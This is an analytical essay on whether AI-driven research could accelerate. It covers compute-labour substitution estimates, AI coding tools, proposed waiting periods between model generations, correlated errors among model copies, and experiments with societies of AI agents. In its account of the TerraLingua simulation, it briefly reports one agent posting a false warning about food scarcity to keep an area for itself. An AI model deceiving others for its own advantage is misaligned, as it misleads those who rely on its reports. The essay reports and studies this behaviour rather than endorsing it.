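In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well research labour can replace computing power, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run. In that case, the software loop accelerates when λ is larger than β, as in Ord's version of Jones's equation. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers eventually limits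 progress, however many copies do the research. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and computing power easy to substitute for each other. At that value, if pay doubles relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee.

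The result reverses when they count experiments instead of computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Suppose the same budget buys ten times as much computing power as before, but the largest models need a hundred times as much. The budget then buys only a tenth as many full-size experiments. By this measure, the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments even as experiments became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, a value the model does not allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

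Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they applied a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one part research to three parts training, to every company and year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant, although the second estimate is supposed to show how companies chose that number. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when the price of computing power is calculated differently. Allowing for the size of training runs also changed the result completely, which should not have happened if computing power were the right thing to count.

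Both estimates also describe companies staffed by people. A million copies of an AI researcher would provide far more labour per chip than any of the four companies had, and extra labour might not replace computing power at that scale even if it can at a smaller one. Much depends on whether researchers can predict how a large model will behave from small experiments. If AI systems were better at this than people, they could test more ideas on the same computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model the computing power needed for experiments and training, so growth might not accelerate even where the model's conditions hold.

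### From written code to released software

Software development already shows what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a process more than the others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that carry out tasks on their own.

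Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are recorded bundles of changes to the code, by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. The effect shrank towards the end of the process:

| Activity | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
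| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, so more code hardly makes up for a shortage of reviewers. If people had to do half the work, that elasticity would limit the total gain to a factor of about 2.5, even if the software did its half instantly.

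The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted them because they had a lot of coding ahead. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for coding tools without AI and found no difference in trends before adoption. Seventeen times as many lines of code also doesn't mean seventeen times as much progress, because longer code is not necessarily better.

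The gap may be even wider in usage. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. Either the additional apps were poor or users need time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings at Anthropic as no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This appears to point the other way, but a company that trains models can score many of its improvements automatically, whereas an app has to find users. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where human review is least likely to slow the work.

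### Making the rounds longer on purpose

Some people now want to set a minimum generation time by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to limit the speed of AI development. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

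A 60-day wait would make a six-month round a third longer, but it would triple a one-month round. So in principle, the wait slows the loop most when the loop is fastest. In Ord's terms, a wait before every improvement would also rule out a singularity, since only finitely many 60-day waits fit into any finite period.

The practical effect looks smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated it with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports these median delays:

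| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement, which lengthens only one round, whereas a waiting period would lengthen every round.

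In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If superintelligence is six generations of models away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, six such waits add up to 84 days at most.

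These delays all come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little. The claim that the effect would be small is more convincing, because a ban on using the newest AI model leaves the rest of the loop running. The estimates may even overstate the delay from Amodei's proposal. Lifland assumes that the 60–90 day wait would apply to every small improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could then keep improving its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

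## How many independent innovators a population of copies contains

If copies of an AI model keep having the same ideas, the duplication parameter λ could be much lower for them than for human researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable.

A population's effective size is the number of independent innovators that would do equally well. It depends on how similar the members are and on what they are trying to do.

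### Averaging out errors

Suppose 1,000 agents estimate the cost of a bridge, and each is typically wrong by 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only 0.3 per cent. But if all the agents learned from data that understate the price of steel, this part of the error is the same in every estimate, and averaging doesn't remove it.

The correlation ρ measures how much two agents' errors have in common. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Correlation multiplies the variance of a group's average by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows for majority votes. N agents are therefore worth only

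N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Their estimate of the bridge's cost is typically wrong by 3.2 per cent.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth | 1 million agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
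| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many agents join.

### Shared mistakes

Measured correlations between copies are far above 0.1. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy.

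Part of the similarity comes from preference optimisation, a training stage that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, so the copies became less independent as they became more accurate.

These figures probably overstate how alike copies would be in research. The questions were about common misconceptions, which push every copy toward the same mistake. Errors also correlate whenever some questions are harder than others, because everyone, including human experts, tends to get the hard ones wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measures correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among independent answers from one model, and attributes them to these differences in difficulty.

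Even different models are only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) also found agreement among models that gave trading advice without contact with one another.

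### When one success is enough

The formula describes how well errors cancel in a shared judgement. In a search for new ideas, failed attempts don't have to cancel, because one success is enough.

Suppose 1,000 copies each try one approach to a problem. Eighty per cent choose the obvious approach, and the rest choose at random from 1,000 others. Any two copies then have a 64 per cent chance of choosing the same approach. Using 0.64 as the correlation in the formula makes the population equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges. Yet the copies still try about 180 different approaches. A thousand researchers with no preference for the obvious approach would try about 630, so the copies lose a lot of variety, but far less than the formula implies.

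Having many copies attempt a problem helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. If the copies vote on the best approach, they will choose the obvious one. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) suggests that varied teams may help mainly by giving a judge more distinct candidates to choose from.

Search also depends on whether copies ever try anything other than the obvious approach. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average.

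Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically have a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people.

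When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 81 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human habits. Either way, most of the answers are obvious and a minority are scattered widely, much as in the example above.

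How a team organises its search can determine whether it explores unusual ideas. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) found that agents tend to stick to one line of reasoning. Working independently, copies of GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35 per cent of 23 hard mathematical problems. A team of four solved 57 per cent. An organisation that deliberately explored alternatives, and had a team check each promising answer, solved 78 per cent with the same model.

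### Making copies differ

An engineer can give copies different instructions, tools, memories or training. In the betting experiment, assigning each copy a role, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing two families of models lowered it to 0.40. Even then, ten agents were equivalent to only a little over two independent forecasters. Making the copies' answers more random lowered the correlation further, to 0.21, but made them less accurate.

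Small gains in independence can still be useful. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) estimated how many distinct sources of information a team contained. This number rose from 1.20 in the least varied team to 1.52 in the most varied, and the accuracy of the teams' votes rose from 81 to 87.5 per cent. However, one team had fewer sources than another but was more accurate.

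Schaeffer and colleagues found that better prompts help to a limited extent. Asking for fresh or unexpected metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48 to about 35 per cent, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas. Giving copies different evidence might do more. A copy that has spent a month on failed battery experiments knows different things from one that has read old patents, whereas a sceptic and an optimist with the same memory only present the same knowledge differently.

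Even one perfect copy can preserve a skill that a small group of people would lose, but perfect copying also removes a source of variety. In Henrich's model, a few learners surpass their teacher through lucky mistakes, which perfect copying rules out. Improvements have to come from what the copies do after copying, though once one finds a better method, the rest can adopt it quickly.

Repetition is less of a problem when attempts can be checked reliably. In the example with 1,000 copies, the population makes about five and a half attempts for each distinct approach. If each attempt takes few resources and a computer can check it, the repetition only makes the search use more resources. If each attempt requires a clinical trial, the cost of repetition may be ruinous.

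### Drift when models learn from each other

Contact between copies can reduce the variety they start with. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard arithmetic problems to groups of 30 agents. A group produced the equivalent of about six distinct answers when each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others', but only 1.8 when the agents debated. Revising alone raised the agents' accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy after debate differed from accuracy after solo revision by at most 3 points.

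Small biases can also build up as text passes from one model to the next. If each rewrite moves a story 2 per cent of the remaining way towards the style that models tend to produce, the story will have moved 64 per cent of the way after 50 rewrites. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested such chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* and found that some properties of a text drift more strongly than others. For example, the pull towards a particular level of toxicity was stronger than the pull towards a particular length. The arrowhead experiments showed similar drift in human chains.

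A group can develop a bias that none of its members shows alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name. Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when their members had no preference alone. This can happen if agents respond slightly more strongly to a success with one name than with another. Testing one copy before deployment would not reveal such a bias.

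*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents converged on one of two meaningless options without being told to or rewarded for it.

### Training on model output

Drift can also occur between generations of models if each learns from text that the previous one wrote. Suppose one text in 100 contains an unusual idea, and a model learns from 100 texts chosen at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the idea, in which case neither the model nor its successors ever learn it.

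In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that this kind of loss can ruin a model. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original text in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

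That experiment discarded most or all of the older data in every generation, which developers don't need to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested adding each generation's output to the existing data instead. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow with every generation, while adding to the data keeps it below about 1.65 times its initial level. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that selecting good outputs with a verifier can also prevent the decline, even if the verifier makes mistakes.

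Training a population of AI agents on model output is risky mainly when nobody keeps the old data or checks the new. But checking only whether answers are correct won't necessarily preserve variety. If models learn only from correct proofs, and nearly all of these use the same method, later models may rarely use another.

### What coordination costs

Working together takes time and computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of tasks, using the same computing budget for each. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 35 per cent for a single agent to 63 per cent for a coordinated team. One agent could study regulation while others examined company filings and operations, and a coordinator combined the results.

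Teams did worse, by contrast, at planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft. The success rate fell from 57 per cent for one agent to between 17 and 35 per cent for teams. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and finish in three steps. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. Across all the tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

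*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with an older model, GPT-4.1. At most one of six team designs beat a comparable single agent. In application-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

Better organisation can keep these costs down. Martin explains that early attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. A platform that showed which statements still needed proof solved the problem. The later team of 1,000 agents used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team of a few dozen, although it also had a newer model and some finished lemmas. Agents that serve different people face a further difficulty. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai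 and colleagues (2026) tested four situations in which users shared a resource, such as a budget. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) divided a fixed number of tokens among 1 to 15 agents that were trying to make a program run faster. After using a quarter of the tokens, teams of 7 and 15 were behind a single agent. By the end, all the programs were almost equally fast. Fifteen agents, each working as fast as the single agent, would reach that point in roughly a fifteenth of the time, so duplicated work did little to slow them in the long run. But the programs may have been close to the best possible speed, which would hide any difference between team sizes.

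### From effective size to λ

If the speed of research were proportional to N_eff, the formula would imply

λ = (1 − ρ) / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, λ is 0.47 for 10 copies, 0.08 for 100 and 0.009 for 1,000. Even if the depletion parameter, β, were only 0.2, as estimated for computer chips, λ would fall to 0.2 at 36 copies and the software loop would stop accelerating.

The result is very different when a search has reliable checking. In the example with the obvious approach, doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 copies raises the number of approaches tried from about 180 to 330, for a λ of 0.86. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 copies adds much less, because few untried approaches remain, and λ falls to about 0.2. λ would rise again if discoveries opened up new approaches.

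Communication can raise the output of a search without changing λ. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* that a team of agents sharing their findings solved as many puzzles as four times as many independent agents. If the factor were always four, λ would be unchanged, because doubling the team would help no more than doubling the number of independent agents. But the advantage grew with team size, which implies a higher λ. Independent agents could still do better when computing power was scarce or progress was hard to measure.

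*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test. Teams had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without access to the original code. One agent's version passed 34 per cent of the tests, 128 agents reached 51 per cent and 1,024 reached 55 per cent. If we treat these scores as a measure of research output, they imply a λ of only 0.07. This may be an underestimate, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent and the last tests are probably the hardest.

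Speed is a better guide. Eight agents took up to 90 minutes to pass 30 per cent of the tests, while 128 agents took at most 30 minutes. If those times are exact, sixteen times as many agents worked three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. The researchers checked progress only at intervals, so the true value could be quite different. Rebuilding a known program is also easier to divide up than original research. A λ of 0.4 would be enough for acceleration if β were 0.2, but not if β were 0.5.

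## Experiments with societies of AI agents

The agents that rebuilt pandoc had six hours and a known target, whereas human knowledge built up over thousands of generations without a set target. Several research groups have created small societies in which AI agents can use what earlier agents left behind.

A society can accumulate knowledge without speeding up. To show acceleration, researchers would have to find that the percentage growth rate of a society's useful knowledge rises over time.

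### Notes that outlast their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world with scarce food and short lives. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells with 50 units of energy each. They lose one unit per step and gain energy by moving onto food. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which inherits a slightly altered version of its parent's personality traits. A run lasts up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes, unless all the agents die sooner.

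All the agents use the same language model, which doesn't learn during the run. Each agent sees only nearby cells and carries a short note to itself from one step to the next. It can leave a lasting record only by creating an artifact, a named text that stays on the grid. Any agent that reaches the artifact can read it, rewrite it, carry it away or destroy it. One agent left path markers that others later used to find food. Another posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, to keep the area for itself.

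The researchers ran a standard version and seven variations, five times each. In the standard version, food is scarce and concentrated in a few places, and the prompt invites agents to choose their own goals. The table gives the results for six of the eight versions.

| Version | Difference from the standard version | Average length of a run, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 1,671 | 5.3 |
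| No motivation | the prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | the prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |
| Long memory | agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | plentiful food, plus the long memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Inert artifacts | agents can write artifacts but cannot see any | 2,251 | 3.3 |

(The other two versions removed the personality traits and charged ten units of energy for each artifact.)

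### Why populations collapsed

The agents with the creative prompt wrote the most and died out soonest. They neglected food and almost never reproduced, so their populations lasted barely longer than one lifetime and left hardly any successors to build on their texts.

Populations also collapsed when food was plentiful. Agents in the abundant world were more aggressive and territorial than in the standard one, and their populations lasted a quarter as long. But the abundant version also gave agents a longer memory, so its results don't show what plentiful food does by itself. The researchers suspect that the long memory overloaded the model, since it shortened runs even where food was scarce.

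Populations that couldn't read any artifacts survived longest. The researchers think these agents coped better because they had less to process. Some of the difference may be luck, since each version was run only five times, but there is no sign that shared knowledge helped populations survive. In the human loop between people and ideas, better techniques fed more people, whereas agents in this world can learn from texts where to find food but can't use them to grow more.

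### What a lineage measures

To trace how artifacts influenced one another, the researchers had Claude models search the logs after each run for cases where an agent reused an earlier artifact, modified it or referred directly to its ideas. These links form family trees. In one, notes about first meetings led to a list of joint projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and eventually to a master plan that also drew on maps of food.

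The longest chain of descent in a run had an average depth of 175 in the standard version and 102 in the abundant one. The researchers conclude that agents in the abundant world rarely built systematically on earlier work. But the standard runs lasted four times as long on average. Dividing average run length by average depth gives one new link every 9.5 steps in the standard version and every 4.1 steps in the abundant one. By this rough measure, lineages grew faster in the abundant version.

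Lineages were shallow in the version with inert artifacts, as expected, because agents can't reuse what they can't see. This comparison confirms that the standard agents were reading and reusing one another's texts, which is a form of accumulation. It doesn't show that the texts improved, since a chain of 175 notes might be mostly rewordings.

Most artifacts scored zero for novelty on a scale from 0 to 5 that compared each one with everything already written in the same run. Only about one in 250 in the standard version scored above 3. The scale favours early texts. A note that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it appeared at step 0. High scores become harder to get as the collection grows, so average novelty could fall even if agents kept having ideas at the same pace.

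The researchers also scored each text's complexity, based on its vocabulary, its sentence structure, and how hard it was to compress or predict. Average complexity was 0.68 in the standard version and 0.60 with inert artifacts, which fits the idea that agents elaborate on what they read. But the creative version had the highest average, 0.73, even though its agents had little time to elaborate on anything. The prompt may explain that score better than accumulated culture does, and greater complexity doesn't necessarily make a text more useful.

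The study compares totals and averages for whole runs, so it doesn't show whether accumulation sped up within a run. Suppose a population stays at 20 agents, each writing 5.3 artifacts in a full lifetime. The society then adds about one artifact per step, so it has about 1,000 after 1,000 steps and 2,000 after 2,000. That growth is linear, with r = 0, even if every new artifact builds on an old one.

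### Inventions that have to work

Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT used a stricter test in SwarmWorld. Hundreds of initially identical agents build devices in a simulated world and write programs to control them, according to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026). The researchers then remove the agents and expose the devices to disturbances the agents never saw. A device passes only if it works, regardless of what the agents wrote about it.

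The agents started out identical and nobody assigned roles, but some became explorers and others became builders, caretakers or coordinators. They could run control programs inherited from other agents without rewriting them. Reuse usually began when an agent came across an existing device, and less often through conversation.

The comparison group searched in isolation, and the researchers kept the best of many separate attempts. The societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but their best device was not clearly better. In a short review, Downes (2026) quotes the paper's description of this result as a "bounded form of swarm advantage".

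The result would make sense if a lucky attempt can produce a good device. Someone who needs only one excellent design can run many isolated searches and discard the failures, but a society that depends on many devices at once needs a variety of them, which also provides material for later inventions. Because its devices had to work, SwarmWorld is better evidence than TerraLingua that agents can accumulate useful technology. But a wider range of devices at the end doesn't show that the society was inventing faster by then.

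*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a real research problem on an exotic state of matter. A swarm outperformed isolated agents that had the same instructions, tools and quota, partly because its members built on one another's findings. However, the study ran only two isolated agents for each comparison, too few to separate typical performance from luck. In one pair, the first agent produced no strong result, while the second reached 11.5 on the study's main measure, the highest of any isolated agent.

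### Keeping a tradition and improving it

In an experiment from June 2026, groups of three agents shared a store of text that steadily decayed. The agents had no memory between turns, but they could send messages and edit the store. With very little prompting, they cooperated, found ways to manage the store and produced texts that changed over time. Patterns in their work lasted longer than they would have if the agents had left the store to decay.

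The three agents show that a group can keep a tradition going even when every individual record is temporary, much as medieval monks preserved manuscripts by copying them before they fell apart. But a tradition can survive for centuries without improving, and long-lasting patterns in a text don't show whether later versions are more useful.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured improvement directly. Their agents were small programs that learned by trial and error, not language models. In one task, an agent had to visit goals in an unknown order on a grid of 49 cells while seeing only nine cells at a time. In another, it had to find a short route through several cities without seeing where all of them were.

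In one version of the experiment, each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation. The older agent appeared less and less often, and by the last trial the new agent had to act without it. The next generation then learned from the best of the new agents. If agents only copied, each generation would be no better than the one before, so Cook and colleagues first trained the agents with an expert that sometimes made mistakes, to teach them to explore as well as imitate.

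Performance improved over the generations, and the final agents did better than a single agent with the same total experience. For example, five generations with 1,000 steps each would be compared with one agent with 5,000 steps. This is clear evidence of accumulation, because the score measures how well agents do the task and total practice is equal.

Cook and colleagues picked the best agent of each generation, which people in a human society have to do for themselves. The tasks also have a best possible score. An agent that already takes the shortest route can't improve on it, so progress has to slow eventually. They could show that culture accumulates in such a system, but not that it keeps accelerating.

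### Discoveries that nobody uses

Getting one copy of a model to use another copy's discovery can be difficult, even though copying the model is easy. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of six identical models in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. The game has 720 items.

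The design followed Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which students searched for virus cures. In some groups, all six models saw one another's moves, while in others they worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair. The groups split into pairs discovered more than the fully connected groups, as in the student experiment, and groups did better than models working alone.

However, both results depended on the assumption that the models copied their neighbours perfectly. In practice, models did not immediately use a neighbour's discovery, even though the prompt told them about it. A single model also explored no better than a program that combined items at random. Current models are far more capable, so these weaknesses may have shrunk.

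Newer agents can also fail to use the knowledge they record. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents work alongside one another. The agents write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them. They also record lessons that they later have to relearn. Giving them a way to search the Village's history did not solve the problem. The number of documents would therefore grow steadily, even though the agents' working knowledge might hardly change.

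### A network of two million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had more than two million members. Most of them work elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers. If a large population were enough to produce shared knowledge, that knowledge should have appeared on Moltbook.

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) posted three kinds of task from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. The hardest were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Others were school arithmetic problems, with each necessary fact given in a separate comment. In the easiest, members had to continue a count, such as 2, 4, 6.

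| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | a correct answer in 4 of 35 discussions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

Li and colleagues conclude that the network has no collective intelligence, meaning that the group doesn't outperform its best members. On the 35 exam questions that received replies, the network got 4 right, while GPT-5.2 alone got 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 7. These numbers are too small to show that discussion made agents worse. The lack of replies is a much stronger finding. Agents that did reply to the arithmetic problems usually combined the scattered facts correctly, so most of the failure came from agents not taking part.

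The agents had little reason to take part, since a stranger's exam question offers no reward. People on a social network might ignore it too, but the study has no human comparison. It shows that putting millions of agents in one place doesn't turn them into a research community, without showing what they could do with a common goal.

The network is also less active than its membership suggests. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, studied the network's first three weeks, by the end of which 2.8 million agents had registered. In the last week, fewer than 7,000 agents wrote the posts that remained after spam was removed. The average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 8.3 in the next three and 1.7 in the final week. Overall, 93 per cent of comments stood alone instead of continuing a conversation.

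Over the three weeks, the network became less interactive as its membership grew. If a larger population automatically shared more ideas, one would expect the opposite. Interest often falls after a new website launches, however, so three weeks of data are weak evidence about the long run.

Moltbook may also be a poor place to look for accumulated knowledge. Chen and colleagues mention a separate marketplace where agents can obtain more than 3,000 tools, such as small programs and instructions for particular jobs. An agent can install one without discussing it. In SwarmWorld, too, reuse usually began with a working device. Counting conversations could therefore miss much of what agents learn from one another.

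Agents do communicate when others have information they need. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents shared information although nobody had told them to cooperate, and they performed better as a result. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI pooled findings unprompted in July 2026.

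### Proofs that later agents can rely on

The agents that Anthropic assigned to Fermat's Last Theorem had a common goal, which Moltbook lacked. In 11 days, a few dozen agents under one researcher produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Mathematicians had already found a proof in the 1990s, so the agents only had to fill in every step in a form that a computer could verify.

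Axiom Math, an AI company, completed a similar project with a much longer proof. Finite groups describe symmetries, and they are built from finite simple groups somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The human proof that mathematicians have found all the finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

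Formal proofs meet several requirements for cumulative culture unusually well. Once the proof checker has accepted an intermediate theorem, every agent can use it without understanding the proof or trusting its author, and repeated copying doesn't degrade it. A toolmaker who learned from a skilled neighbour had no guarantee that the technique was sound or that it would survive copying intact.

People still chose the theorem, set up the team and directed the work, the tasks that would matter most in a self-sustaining society. Both teams also had a fixed goal and could stop once they reached it.

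The completion times also don't show whether the agents got faster over time. The first Fermat team proved an average of about 2,700 intermediate theorems a day. If the daily number rose, the growing library of finished results might have helped, or the agents might have left the easier theorems until last.

### What it would take to measure acceleration

Agents have accumulated texts, skills, working devices and checked proofs, but none of these experiments measured whether the rate of accumulation rose. TerraLingua's published data include when agents created each artifact, so others could start by comparing how quickly artifacts appeared early and late in a run. But a count would give a copied greeting the same weight as a new way to find food.

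A better experiment would measure usefulness on a fixed scale, such as the number of different devices that pass the same set of tests. It would also keep the model and the computing power constant, so that neither could explain faster discovery. Researchers could let some societies keep their accumulated knowledge and erase it in others. If the knowledge speeds up discovery, the societies that lost it should slow down.

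Weak acceleration would be hard to detect even then. A few runs might be enough to detect acceleration if r is 2, but if r is 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If doubling times typically varied by 20 per cent from run to run for unrelated reasons, researchers would need roughly 70 runs to tell with reasonable confidence that one doubling was faster than the last. TerraLingua had five runs for each version.

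An experiment that tests the whole loop between population and ideas would also have to let discoveries support a larger population. TerraLingua's agents could multiply, but nothing they wrote could increase the food supply. The proof teams produced valuable results, but people decided how many agents to run.

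## Using human history to forecast artificial societies

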